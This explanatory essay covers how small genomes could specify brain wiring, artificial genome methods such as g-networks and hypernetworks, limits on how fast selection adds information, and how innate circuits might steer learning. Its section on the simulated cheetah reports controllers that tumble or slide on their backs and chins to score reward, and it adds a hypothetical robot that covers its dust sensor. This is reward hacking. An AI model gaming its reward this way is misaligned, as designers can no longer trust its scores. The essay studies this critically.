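A mutation to the rule can also have a much larger effect. Changing one bit in the full table adds or removes one connection, while changing one of the rule's 8 bits can give nearly every neuron a new diagonal connection, about a million in all. In terms of Lande's equation, the rule creates strong covariances between connections, so selection on a few of them changes them all. This helps adaptation if the same change is useful everywhere and hinders it otherwise.

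Real neurons do not all follow the same rule. Many carry molecules on their surfaces that growing nerve fibres can recognise. All the cells have the same DNA, but chemical signals from surrounding cells help determine which genes are active in each place, so the cells come to carry different surface molecules. With 16 kinds of neuron, a table of which kinds connect to which takes 16 × 16 = 256 bits, however many neurons there are of each kind.

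Markers can also identify single neurons. Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador (2021), in an earlier version of the 2024 study, note that log₂(N) yes-or-no markers are enough to give each neuron in a network of N a unique combination. A million neurons need 20 markers, and doubling the network adds one more. But a table with an entry for every pair of 20-marker combinations would have 2⁴⁰ entries, about as many as a table of every pair of neurons. Specifying the connections takes less information when they follow a simple rule based on the markers, such as "connect if the first three match".

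Evolution can also reuse a circuit. If a module of 100 neurons needs a table of 10,000 bits, an embryo can build 10,000 copies from that table, for a total of a million neurons. Specifying the connections between modules takes a few more bits. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, consists largely of copies of one basic circuit. In support of this idea, Zador points out that the visual and auditory cortices have closely similar wiring, although they process different signals.

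Shuvaev and colleagues see a limit to explanations of this kind. Identical modules can filter an image, but they cannot encode something as specific as a rat's inborn fear of the smell of foxes. That fear requires particular neurons to connect to particular others, so the genome would again have to list some connections individually. Their experiments, in which a small network has to generate the weights of a larger one, test how much specific behaviour a short description can produce.

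### Programs that unpack a network

Computer scientists have built several kinds of rule-based artificial genome. They differ in what each generation inherits and in how a program turns it into a working network.

HyperNEAT, from 2009, evolves a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that generates the weights of a larger one. The CPPN takes the positions of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Its units can apply functions such as bell curves and sine waves, which tend to produce regular patterns when one feeds into another.

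Suppose that the neurons lie along a line from −1 to 1, at positions x₁ and x₂, and that the small network computes

weight = e^(−(x₁ − x₂)²/s²)

A small genome can specify a large neural network by encoding a formula that computes the weight between any two neurons from their positions. A program builds the network by evaluating the formula for every pair. In one such formula, neurons much closer together than a distance s get a weight near 1, and distant ones get a weight near 0. Replacing each position with its absolute value makes the left half of the network mirror the right. Multiplying by a sine wave in x₁, the first neuron's position, divides the neurons into bands with alternating positive and negative weights. The formula works equally well for a hundred neurons or a million. Offspring inherit only the formula, and a mutation that changes s widens or narrows every neuron's reach.

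Hypernetworks also use a small network to generate the weights of a larger one, but engineers usually train them by gradient descent. The large network attempts the task, and the computer works out how the error depends on each of its weights and how each of those weights depends on the small network. Training then adjusts the small network's weights rather than the large network's. The small network's input can be a short description of each layer instead of a position, and training adjusts that description too.

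A neural developmental program resembles embryonic growth more closely than HyperNEAT does. It starts with one or a few cells, each containing a copy of the same small network. At each step, a cell's copy receives signals from the cells connected to it and determines whether the cell divides and which connections it makes. Growth stops after a number of steps, and the resulting network is tested on the task. Cells with identical instructions develop differently because their surroundings differ. HyperNEAT computes the final weights directly, which makes it easier to run, but it cannot reproduce effects that depend on the order of events during growth.

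A set of training examples can also serve as a genome. In *Behaviour Distillation*, Lupu, Lu and colleagues (2024) evolved sets of examples, each pairing a situation with the action to take in it. In every generation, new networks learned from the candidate sets by gradient descent, and their performance determined the next candidates. Training on just four examples could make networks competitive at controlling simulated bodies.

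In one version, the learner always started with the same weights, and this version beat direct evolution of the weights on all eight movement tasks. In the other, the researchers kept redrawing the starting weights so that the resulting examples could teach other networks too. This version matched or beat direct evolution on only six of the tasks, but its examples did train networks with different architectures. An inherited description can thus rely on details of the system that unpacks it, and the more it relies on them, the less useful it is to other systems.

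Clune and colleagues compared direct and indirect encodings in 2011 and found that indirect encoding helps more on regular problems than on irregular ones. This may be because an indirect encoding can reuse descriptions. A controller for a robot with four identical legs can use one description of a leg four times. If one leg is shorter, the description needs an exception, and if all four have different faults, it may be simpler to specify each leg separately. The benefit of a short genome therefore depends on whether an animal's environment has regularities that the available rules can express.

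### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue against the common description of the genome as a blueprint. They point out that each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the finished building, whereas no stretch of DNA corresponds to the left elbow. A blueprint also shows what to build but not how to build it. They think a recipe is a better comparison, because it relies on the chemistry of baking without describing it, but they find this comparison too vague to turn into mathematics.

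They instead compare the genome to part of a variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that can generate new images. The encoder reduces each training image to a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. Because the list is too short to store every pixel, training leads the network to capture general features, such as what horses tend to look like. Feeding new lists to the decoder then produces images of horses that were not in the training set. In the analogy, evolution corresponds to the encoder, the DNA sequence to the latent variables, and development to the decoder.

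The comparison explains how breeders can often change one trait without changing the average of the others, even though thousands of genetic variants affect a typical trait and a typical variant affects many traits. Similarly, each latent variable in an image generator may affect the whole face, but changing many variables at once in the right direction can add glasses without changing the person's age. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that evolution finds such independent directions when different features of the environment vary independently.

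The comparison with an autoencoder is weakest at the encoder. An encoder takes an image and computes its latent variables, but no biological process takes an adult body and produces the corresponding DNA. Selection only makes existing genetic variants more or less common, depending on how well the organisms that develop from them reproduce. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge that this way of encoding is extremely indirect, and that it happens across a whole lineage, while each individual only decodes its genome.

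An embryo builds its decoder as it develops, by making new cell types that read the genome differently from earlier cells, whereas an autoencoder's decoder is complete before it produces an image. Genetically identical animals differ because molecules inside their cells behave noisily during development, while a variational autoencoder varies its output by sampling the latent variables at random.

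### What the size of the genome limits

Development also draws on information outside the genome. A fertilised egg contains proteins in particular places and chemical marks that make some genes easier to read than others. Much of this depends on the mother's genes, so not all of it counts as additional inheritance. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that one could treat the genome and the egg together as the generative model. Physics contributes too, so the genome need not describe how proteins fold or membranes stretch.

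The environment can also determine which of several possible outcomes a genome produces. In some reptiles, the temperature of the egg determines the animal's sex. In many ants and bees, the same genome can produce a queen or a worker.

In the brain, experience adds much more. Rats inherit a tendency to form place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and a map of space appears in young pups the first time they explore outside the nest. But the contents of the map depend on where they have been. Zador gives human face recognition as another example, in which innate circuits favour faces and people learn which face belongs to whom. Neural activity can also organise wiring in detail. In models of the visual cortex, simple rules that strengthen or weaken connections with use produce orderly columns of neurons that respond to edges at different angles.

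An adult brain can therefore contain far more information than the genome. A complete description of the brain would include what the inherited rules produced, what the person learned, and many accidents of growth that may have no function. Following a fixed rule adds no information. The grid of a million neurons has a very long wiring list, but anyone who knows the 28 bits and how to read them can reproduce it exactly. The size of the genome limits only how much information can pass through it from parents to offspring.

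### How fast selection can add information

A genome may also hold less information than it has room for because selection adds information slowly. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura proposed measuring genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that the same result would arise by chance. A sequence that would turn up once in 1,024 random trials contains 10 bits.

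Kimura concluded that a population can gain at most one bit per generation, if a generation is the time in which it could double. Suppose that half of the young carry some variant, and that only half can survive. At best, the survivors are exactly the carriers, which settles one yes-or-no question, or one bit. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring, the long-run gain is less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 2 bits for eight. This limit applies to the combined gain across everything under selection, including eyes, immune defences and behaviour.

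The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999 for populations that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G sites, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The gain is at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination.

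The square root comes from the standard deviation of the number of good sites. Random genomes with 10,000 sites have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 sites. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes in the next generation, which restores most of the spread without lowering the average, so selection can make a similar gain again. For 10⁸ sites, the first gain would be about 4,000. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), a review, describes the same contrast between sexual and asexual populations.

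The Construction Physics newsletter article *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* compares asexual and sexual reproduction in a small simulation. Each population had 100 creatures with 200 genes each, about half of them good, and the fittest 100 of 200 offspring survived each generation. An asexual population with a mutation rate of 0.2% per gene averaged about 187 good genes after 200 generations, a gain of roughly 0.4 per generation. A sexual population reached all 200 in 33 generations, a gain of about 3 per generation. In a creature with 150 good genes out of 200, three out of four random mutations do harm, while recombination is harmless on average. But the sexual population had no mutations, so it could only combine good genes that its founders already had. A real population would run out of these and have to wait for new ones.

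Worden rejects MacKay's result because the effects of real genes don't simply add up. In a chain of chemical reactions, every enzyme has to work, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. This objection only partly succeeds. If each good gene multiplies fitness by the same factor, the creature with the most good genes is still the fittest, and selection that keeps the fitter half leaves the same survivors as it would if fitness were a sum. The objection is much stronger for parts that are useless until all of them are in place, because a creature with nine of the ten necessary genes has no advantage over one with none. Worden also measures only the information that shows in bodies and behaviour, while MacKay counts good sites in the DNA.

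Hledík and colleagues offer definitions that cover both. They compare the outcomes evolution would produce with and without selection, and measure the difference in bits. Selection that fixes n letters of DNA exactly adds 2n bits, but it can also spread a single bit over many sites by making the good letter at each site slightly more likely. They show that the phenotype can't contain more information than the genotype, which can't contain more than the state of the whole population.

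They then prove a general bound on the last of these. In one generation, it can rise by at most

k × N × C

where N is the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it, in bits. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If N is 1,000 and C is 0.01, the most that can be gained is 10 bits without sex and 20 with it. One bit per generation is therefore not a universal limit, although a ceiling that grows with the population may lie far above what actually happens. Selection adds the most information for a given amount of variation in fitness when it acts weakly on many sites.

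Estimates for recent human evolution depend heavily on the model. Two million years is about 80,000 generations of 25 years. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, for the brain and the rest of the body together. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design compared with what it shares with other mammals. In MacKay's model, by contrast, 80,000 generations would be enough to set 10⁸ sites. MacKay's model is probably more accurate for a trait like brain size, which many genes affect slightly, and Worden's for a new circuit that works only when complete.

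Selection also has to preserve the instructions it has added, because mutations keep damaging them. Each additional useful instruction is one more to protect, whereas mutations in DNA that does nothing are harmless. A genome can therefore be much longer without containing proportionally more instructions. This weakens an argument by Zador, who points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so ours could have been much longer. He infers that the human genome's limited capacity may be an advantage, since it favours general wiring rules over special cases.

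## What happens to a network's behaviour when a small "genome" must generate its weights?

Researchers can use artificial networks to test Zador's suggestion that a small genome is an advantage. Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to recognise images, play video games and run, with a much smaller network generating their weights. They hoped this would act as a regulariser, meaning that it would discourage the networks from fitting peculiarities of their training examples that don't recur in new ones. On some tasks it did, and a simulated cheetah ran normally instead of tumbling along on its head. On other tasks, the small network only gave learning a better starting point.

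### The training cycle

In Shuvaev and colleagues' work, a small g-network (for "genome") generates the weights of a p-network (for "phenotype"), which does the task. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which stands for the molecular markers on a real neuron. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons produces the whole p-network.

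For handwritten digits, the p-network has 784 input neurons (one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image), 800 neurons in a hidden layer and 10 outputs. Each neuron has a 10-bit label. To find the weight between a pixel and hidden neuron 412, the g-network receives the pixel's row and column, at 5 bits each, followed by 0110011100, which is 412 in binary. It outputs one number, such as 0.03. One version of the genome has 1,973 adjustable numbers and generates a p-network with 636,010, a 322-fold compression.

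Training goes through a cycle:

1. Train the p-network briefly on the task by gradient descent. For the digits, each round used 10,000 images.
2. Train the g-network, also by gradient descent, to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the labels.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's output.
4. Go back to step 1. The digit experiment repeated the cycle 500 times.

The main test is how well the p-network does immediately after step 3, before it trains any further. The stated aim is to minimise

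J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the genome, E₀ is the error of the untrained p-network that it generates, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets the price of size in units of error. For example, a genome of 1,973 numbers gave an error of 0.06 on the digits, and one of 613 numbers gave 0.21. If γ is 0.00001, J is about 0.08 for the larger genome and 0.22 for the smaller, so the larger is better. If γ is 0.0002, the totals are about 0.45 and 0.33, and the smaller is better. In practice, the researchers fixed the size of the g-network in advance and only reduced the error.

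Step 2 compares only weights, so the task affects the genome only through what the p-network learned in step 1. Repeating the two steps is probably essential, because a p-network trained to the end in the ordinary way may have weights with no pattern that a small network could reproduce. With repetition, each round of training starts from weights that the g-network can already generate and moves only a short distance from them.

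Deeper networks needed an extra step. When an untrained g-network generated all the weights of a nine-layer network, signals died out as they passed through the layers, so gradient descent could not train it. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore blended the p-network's own trained weights with the g-network's output in the early rounds. The share of trained weights in round n was e^(−n/20), or about 61% in round 10 and under 1% by round 100.

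### Digits, clothes and house numbers

The image tasks were MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and airplanes. A network with random weights gets about 10% right on either. The scores below are for images the networks had not trained on.

| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary training, uncompressed |
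|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

To test whether the g-network had learned only what sizes of weight are generally useful, the researchers shuffled the weights it generated for MNIST. Accuracy fell to chance, so the innate ability depended on which connection had which weight. But the shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so some of the benefit for later learning came from the sizes alone.

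Part of the success on MNIST may also come from the labels, which the researchers designed. They wrote each pixel's position in Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by one bit. Moving from column 15 to column 16 changes all five bits in ordinary binary (01111 to 10000) but only one in Gray code (01000 to 11000). So the g-network received similar inputs for neighbouring pixels, which makes smooth patterns easier to generate. The compression figures exclude the information built into the labels, just as a genome's size excludes the physics an embryo relies on.

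Compression changed the features the p-network used. Its typical patterns of weights across the image resembled Gabor filters, which are striped patches that respond to edges at a certain angle, as many neurons in the visual cortex do, whereas those of an ordinary network resembled particular digits. When Shuvaev and colleagues tried the compressed network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes in the same format, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights. We might have expected it to adapt easily, since edges occur in all sorts of pictures, but they suspect that both datasets are too simple to require general features.

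The result was better with CIFAR-10, where the new task was reading house numbers in street photographs. An ordinary network needed about 20 passes through the training images, while one that started with weights copied from a CIFAR-10 network needed only one. The genome contained only about a hundredth as many numbers, but weights from a g-network worked equally well, so the compression had preserved whatever made the copied weights useful for this task.

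The benefit came mostly from the early layers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer and left the others random, the network with generated weights reached 50% correct after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the network with directly copied weights. When they transferred only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than one with no transfer. This fits the usual view that early layers detect things like edges and colours, while the last layers combine them into categories such as cats, which don't help with reading numbers.

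On CIFAR-10 itself, the compressed genome gave the p-network a head start but did not make it learn faster. The p-network started at 76% and improved from there just as an ordinary network does after it has trained up to 76%.

### A cheetah that runs instead of tumbling

The next experiments used reinforcement learning on Atari games. In BeamRider, a game about shooting enemy ships, the p-network had about 3.3 million weights. Its scores in its first games stayed close to the trained score at up to about 3,500-fold compression, which left a genome of fewer than 1,000 numbers. Results on Space Invaders were similar. The BeamRider result is less impressive than the compression suggests, because ordinary training only about doubled an untrained network's score on that game, compared with an almost tenfold increase on MNIST.

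In the most interesting task, HalfCheetah, a simulated animal has to move forward as fast as possible. Its controller receives 17 numbers describing the body's position and movement, and outputs the torques for six joints. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with the force used, regardless of whether the animal stays on its feet.

After several thousand attempts, uncompressed controllers sometimes made the animal run normally. More often, it tumbled on its head or flipped over and slid on its back. The researchers illustrate one that moved by sliding intermittently on its chin. These methods often earned about as much reward as running. Shuvaev and colleagues call them reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend.

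A 4.9-fold compression reduced the controller from 6,092 numbers to about 1,240. The compressed controllers ran conventionally from their first attempt and scored close to the best they would later reach. None learned to tumble or flip. This "first attempt" came after the whole training cycle, so the controllers already had a long history of practice, as a newborn animal has a long history of selection.

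The researchers then increased gravity by 50%. The compressed controllers did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed ones, which started with all their trained weights, improved much more slowly. Shuvaev and colleagues explain that tumbling and sliding don't work well in the stronger gravity, so the uncompressed controllers had to unlearn them first. If so, compression helped only by producing a better gait. Comparing the compressed controllers with the few uncompressed ones that ran normally would show whether compression also helps in some other way.

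This evidence suggests that a small genome can prevent reward hacking, but there isn't much of it. The learning curves come from four runs. The paper describes the uncompressed gaits with words like "typically" and "sometimes" and gives no counts. The compression was also mild compared with a factor of about a million for the human cortex.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the size of the genome as the cause. In the main text, Shuvaev and colleagues compare the compressed controllers only with ordinary uncompressed ones, but the compressed controllers also went through a cycle that repeatedly replaced their weights with smoothed copies. The smoothing might matter more than the size. To find out, one could run the same cycle with a g-network large enough to reproduce every weight, and give ordinary controllers a standard regulariser, such as a penalty on large weights.

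They also describe the tumbling as a form of overfitting, which is only partly right. A student who memorises the answers to last year's exam and then fails this year's has overfitted. The tumbling animal did well by the stated reward in its training conditions, and its method became a weakness only when gravity changed. The original fault was in the reward, which was based on speed when the designers wanted running.

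A small genome favours behaviour that a short description can produce, whether or not the designers wanted it. For this animal, that behaviour was apparently running. In other cases the unintended method may be the simpler one. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on a dust sensor, covering the sensor takes much less skill than cleaning the house, so compressing the robot's controller would do little to prevent this.

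### Adjusting the wiring rules directly

Other researchers have removed the step in which a g-network copies trained weights. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, let the error on the task adjust the wiring rules themselves. In their model, each neuron expresses a number of genes at various levels, and a table gives the strength of the interaction between every pair of genes:

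W = X O Yᵀ

Here X lists the gene levels of the sending neurons, Y those of the receiving neurons, and O is the table of interactions. Suppose a sending neuron expresses only gene 1, at level 2, and a receiving neuron expresses only gene 2, at level 3. If the table gives 0.1 for this pair of genes, the weight is 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. After each batch of images, the computer calculates how the error depends on X, Y and O, and adjusts these rather than the weights. It then discards the old weights and generates new ones.

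Storing a separate list of gene levels for every neuron takes many numbers. In a small digit classifier with a single layer of weights, nine genes were enough to match ordinary training, but the lists contained 90% as many numbers as the weights they replaced. The researchers saved far more by placing the neurons on a grid. Each gene is most active at one point and fades with distance, so three numbers describe its levels in a whole layer, however many neurons the layer contains. In a larger digit network, about 160 numbers replaced some 620,000 weights and still gave over 80% accuracy. That is a 4,000-fold compression, whereas a g-network reached 79% accuracy at 1,038-fold compression.

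But Barabási and colleagues also tried a non-biological encoding, which multiplies a fixed table of random numbers by a small table that training adjusts. On the larger network, this did about as well as the genes on a grid. So the extreme compression is possible mostly because recognising digits takes few adjustable numbers, and almost any reasonable way of restricting them works. The form of the restriction may still affect what the network learns. The random encoding's weights traced the outlines of particular characters, while the spatial genes produced more general patterns that transferred better to other images.

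The other main experiment trained networks to learn quickly. Each network was given one example of each of five handwritten characters, took two steps of gradient descent, and then classified new examples. An outer loop adjusted the wiring rules to improve the score after those two steps. A 10-fold compressed network reached 90.5% accuracy, an uncompressed network with the same outer loop reached 89.5%, and a 1,000-fold compressed one still reached 83.2%. With more training, the uncompressed network overfitted and its accuracy declined, while the accuracy of the compressed networks stayed stable.

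Compression thus mainly added stability. The ability to learn from a single example came from the outer loop, since the uncompressed network had it too. The outer loop's role may also explain why Shuvaev and colleagues saw no faster learning. They designed their cycle to produce good performance before any learning, which it did.

### Repeating a circuit to remember more

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to recurrent networks, whose connections feed activity back so that they can hold information over time. The networks received a stream of ones and zeros. In one task, they had to report whether the last n digits contained an odd number of ones. For 1011, the answer is yes. In the other, they had to report whether the latest digit matched the one n steps earlier. A single network had to answer for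 every n up to some maximum.

The network grew as the task became harder. A module of 20 to 80 neurons first learned to handle n = 2. When it was over 98% accurate, the program added a copy of it, with the same internal weights, to handle n = 3, and so on. In half of the networks, gradient descent directly adjusted the weights of the connections from each module to the next. In the other half, it adjusted a g-network with three layers of 16 neurons, which generated each of these weights from the numbers identifying the two connected neurons and the module.

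With 80 neurons per module, each link between modules has 6,400 weights. Reaching n = 40 takes 38 links, so gradient descent must adjust 243,200 weights if it trains them directly. The g-network solved equally hard tasks with orders of magnitude fewer adjustable parameters, and its size barely increased as the network added modules.

Hamidi and colleagues then added random noise to the weights of networks that could handle n up to 40. Larger modules were more robust to the noise under both kinds of training. In modules with fewer than 60 neurons, the generated weights were significantly more robust than the directly trained ones, with eight runs for each condition. Scale may explain part of this difference. The two kinds of weights differ in scale but received noise of the same absolute size, which disturbs large weights proportionally less than small ones.

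The generated links were also far more regular. Across modules, the weights of corresponding connections had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 in directly trained networks. Rebuilding the generated links to 90% accuracy took a handful of basic patterns, while rebuilding the directly trained ones took more than 20. Some of this regularity is expected, since a small g-network that receives the module's number as one of its inputs tends to produce similar weights for every module. More surprisingly, nearly the same wiring, repeated dozens of times, was enough to solve both tasks. Direct training left each link with its own unrelated wiring, because nothing required it to reuse a pattern.

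The g-networks were much more sensitive to their random starting weights than directly trained networks were, and with some starting weights they took a long time to begin solving the tasks.

### Leaving some of the wiring to chance

In all of these models, the same genome always produces the same network. Real development is noisier, and even identical twins have different brains. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues therefore used a genome that sorts neurons into types and gives only a mean and a spread for the weights between each pair of types. A program then draws each weight at random from that distribution. For two layers of 128 neurons each, with 16 types per layer, 512 numbers describe the 16,384 connections.

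On MNIST and CIFAR images, random wiring did better than the g-network of Shuvaev and colleagues at high compression and worse at low compression. It did worse at low compression because the training method penalises a spread close to zero, so the genome can never set a weight exactly. This matters little at high compression, where the genome is too small to specify the weights exactly anyway.

Chance reduced performance more in movement tasks. Even with as many types as neurons, and so no compression, the networks earned about 75% of an ordinary controller's reward for a four-legged Ant and about 45% for HalfCheetah. Lachi and colleagues report HalfCheetah's scores but not its gaits, so their experiment doesn't test whether compression prevents tumbling.

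They also compared randomly drawn Ant controllers with a controller in which every weight had its mean value. The random ones did better on average. Gradient descent improved the average score of the networks that the program drew, but training never evaluated the network with the mean weights. That network can therefore end up performing worse than the ones around it.

Random wiring also produced specialists. Lachi and colleagues drew 100 controllers for a simulated four-legged robot from a single genome and tested them on rough ground and on stairs. A controller's performance on one barely predicted its performance on the other. In nature, such variety could help some members of a family survive whatever conditions they meet. The survivors would pass on the genome that produces the variety, but not the particular wiring that saved them.

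### From g-networks to real genomes

Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both learning and "evolution", which they say they did for efficiency. Blind mutation and selection can also follow a gradient on average, but they do so less efficiently as more values mutate, so a small genome helps. By the earlier formula of 0.56/√N, about 0.07% of a typical random step is useful when all 636,010 weights of the digit network mutate separately, compared with about 1.3% when only the 1,973 numbers of its g-network mutate. Selection could therefore plausibly find good small genomes too, although a single mutation could then alter hundreds of thousands of weights at once and would have to be very small for the formula to hold.

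The training cycle is also Lamarckian, which is a more serious difference. Each g-network copies weights that the p-network acquired by learning, as if a pianist's practice changed the DNA in her eggs. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but they argue that the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution and compare their cycle to the Baldwin effect. However, the Baldwin effect depends on suitable mutations arising, while the training cycle directly copies the result of learning.

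The experiments of Barabási and colleagues answer this objection better. Their genome changes according to how well its networks perform, without copying any learned weights, and those networks still recognise digits from the start. Good inborn performance from a small genome therefore does not depend on Lamarckian inheritance. HalfCheetah's running might depend on it, because that result comes only from the Lamarckian cycle. The method of Barabási and colleagues is unrealistic in another way, since it computes how each gene contributed to each error, and no biological process carries that information back to an animal's eggs or sperm.

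The experiments also leave unclear how much of the benefit is specific to genomes. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that pruning can often remove 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. This and the success of the random encoding suggest that many tasks have compact solutions and that various restrictions can lead to them. The experiments make it more believable that a small genome pushed evolution towards general wiring rules, but they don't show that it did so better than other pressures on a brain, such as the energy and space that connections take up.

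An experiment closer to biology would evolve the g-network by mutation and selection, without using gradients or copying learned weights. Hamidi and colleagues propose evolutionary algorithms for future work, partly because these would allow genomes to recombine. In HalfCheetah, such an experiment would show whether selection on a small genome also leads to running, or whether some lineages still end up sliding on their backs.

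## Does gradient training face the same bottleneck as the genome?

In the plainest sense, gradient training has no genomic bottleneck. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network, and engineers can copy the finished weights exactly. If a model learns French in training, every copy can use French without further training. Children, by contrast, still have to learn their parents' language, because selection changes only the genome.

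Training might still favour short descriptions for other reasons. Most settings of a network's weights may produce simple behaviour, and some forms of training supply so little information that a few numbers can store it.

### Weights, data and code in bits

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is a large open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. At 16 bits each, its 397 billion weights take up about 6.4 × 10¹² bits, or 794 gigabytes.

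*LoRA Without Regret*, from the company Thinking Machines, says that leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. If a model learns from 20 trillion tokens, and identifying each one in its vocabulary takes 18 bits, the text comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. If the training code has 100,000 lines of 40 characters, at 8 bits per character, it comes to 3.2 × 10⁷ bits. The length of the code is only a guess, but a tenfold error would not change the comparison much.

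| | Bits | Relative to the human genome |
|---|---|---|
| Training code (assumed length) | 3.2 × 10⁷ | about 1/190 |
| Human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| Weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 6.4 × 10¹² | about 1,100 |
| Training text (assumed 20 trillion tokens) | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 60,000 |
| Wiring of the human brain, using Zador's figures | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 600,000 |

If training corresponds to evolution, the weights correspond to the genome. The weights are also the finished network, so the network doesn't have to be compressed into a smaller description. This bottleneck is also absent if only pretraining corresponds to evolution, because the pretrained weights take up as much space as the final ones.

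If training corresponds to a lifetime, the code corresponds to the genome. The weights are about 200,000 times larger than the code, which is not far from Zador's ratio for people. But gradient descent happens after the bottleneck, so the bottleneck limits what engineers can write into the code, not what gradient descent can change. Engineers also give the next model the whole training text, and can start it from the old weights. People pass on books too, but a child reads far less than the 20 trillion tokens a model can be trained on.

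Pretraining does involve a different kind of compression. Much of any text is predictable, and Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that a model could learn about 3 bits from each token. For 20 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10¹³ bits, about nine times what the weights can hold. The model therefore cannot store everything, but ninefold compression is very mild compared with the human case.

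### Concepts that do not exist at birth

A genome too small to describe an adult's knowledge has to leave most concepts to learning. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that such a genome therefore cannot attach feelings to those concepts directly.

Turner's main example is the fear of death. To hardwire this fear, the genome would have to specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about death. But the cortex probably starts with random connections, and experience determines which neurons come to represent death. Genes lay down circuits in the embryo, before the concept exists, so those circuits have no fixed place to connect to. Turner compares this to building an AI that values trees. Before training, nobody can write a program that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows how the network will represent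 a tree.

Turner concludes that no inherited circuit detects whether you are thinking about cheating on your partner, whether a cost is already sunk, or whether someone has higher status than you. He makes an exception for the senses. For example, nerve cells from the eye reach predictable places in the brain, so genes could specify a circuit there that recognises cute faces and triggers a reward.

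Turner argues against the idea that concepts form in roughly the same place in everyone, so that a circuit could find them by position. He points out that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, yet blind people care about others just as sighted people do. This is a good argument against searching by position, but evolution could have found another method. Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

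He lowered the figure partly because of an old dispute about chicks. Konrad Lorenz regarded their pecking as innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited research by Kuo that traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. This seems weak support for the lower figure, because genes could be responsible for those movements and for how they develop into pecking.

Turner's argument depends on the size of the genome at only one step. A genome large enough to encode an adult's entire wiring diagram could specify the concept of death and the fear of it together. The actual genome is too small for that, so the concept has to be learned, which raises the problem of how the genome could locate it.

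### How inherited circuits steer a learning brain

Byrnes proposes how genes can influence what people want without finding any concepts. He divides the brain into two parts, a division that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also describes. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the cerebellum, and begins without knowledge, like a network with random weights. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify.

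Suppose a child tastes honey for the first time. Nerves from the tongue reach the brainstem at a place that genes can specify, and a steering circuit there responds to sweetness with a reward. The learning subsystem learns to predict the reward from what tends to come before it, such as the sight of a golden jar. The next time the child thinks of climbing up to the cupboard, the learning subsystem predicts sweetness, and the steering subsystem rewards the thought before the child has tasted anything. The child now wants the jar, although no gene contains information about jars.

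The anatomy fits this picture fairly well. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, as we would expect if genes specify the circuits there in more detail. The description of those circuits needn't be very long. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe the brain's innate reward circuits, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes. At 40 characters per line, 5,000 lines are 1.6 million bits, less than 1% of even the lower estimate of the useful part of the genome.

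Social instincts are harder to explain, because no nerve carries a signal that a friend is sad or that a rival is winning. Byrnes calls this a "symbol grounding problem", because a person's learned knowledge of the world is a huge structure without labels that an inherited circuit could use. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he describes some ways such instincts might work, but he presents them as examples of the kind of mechanism to look for, not as complete or accurate descriptions.

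### Snakes, imprinting and jealousy

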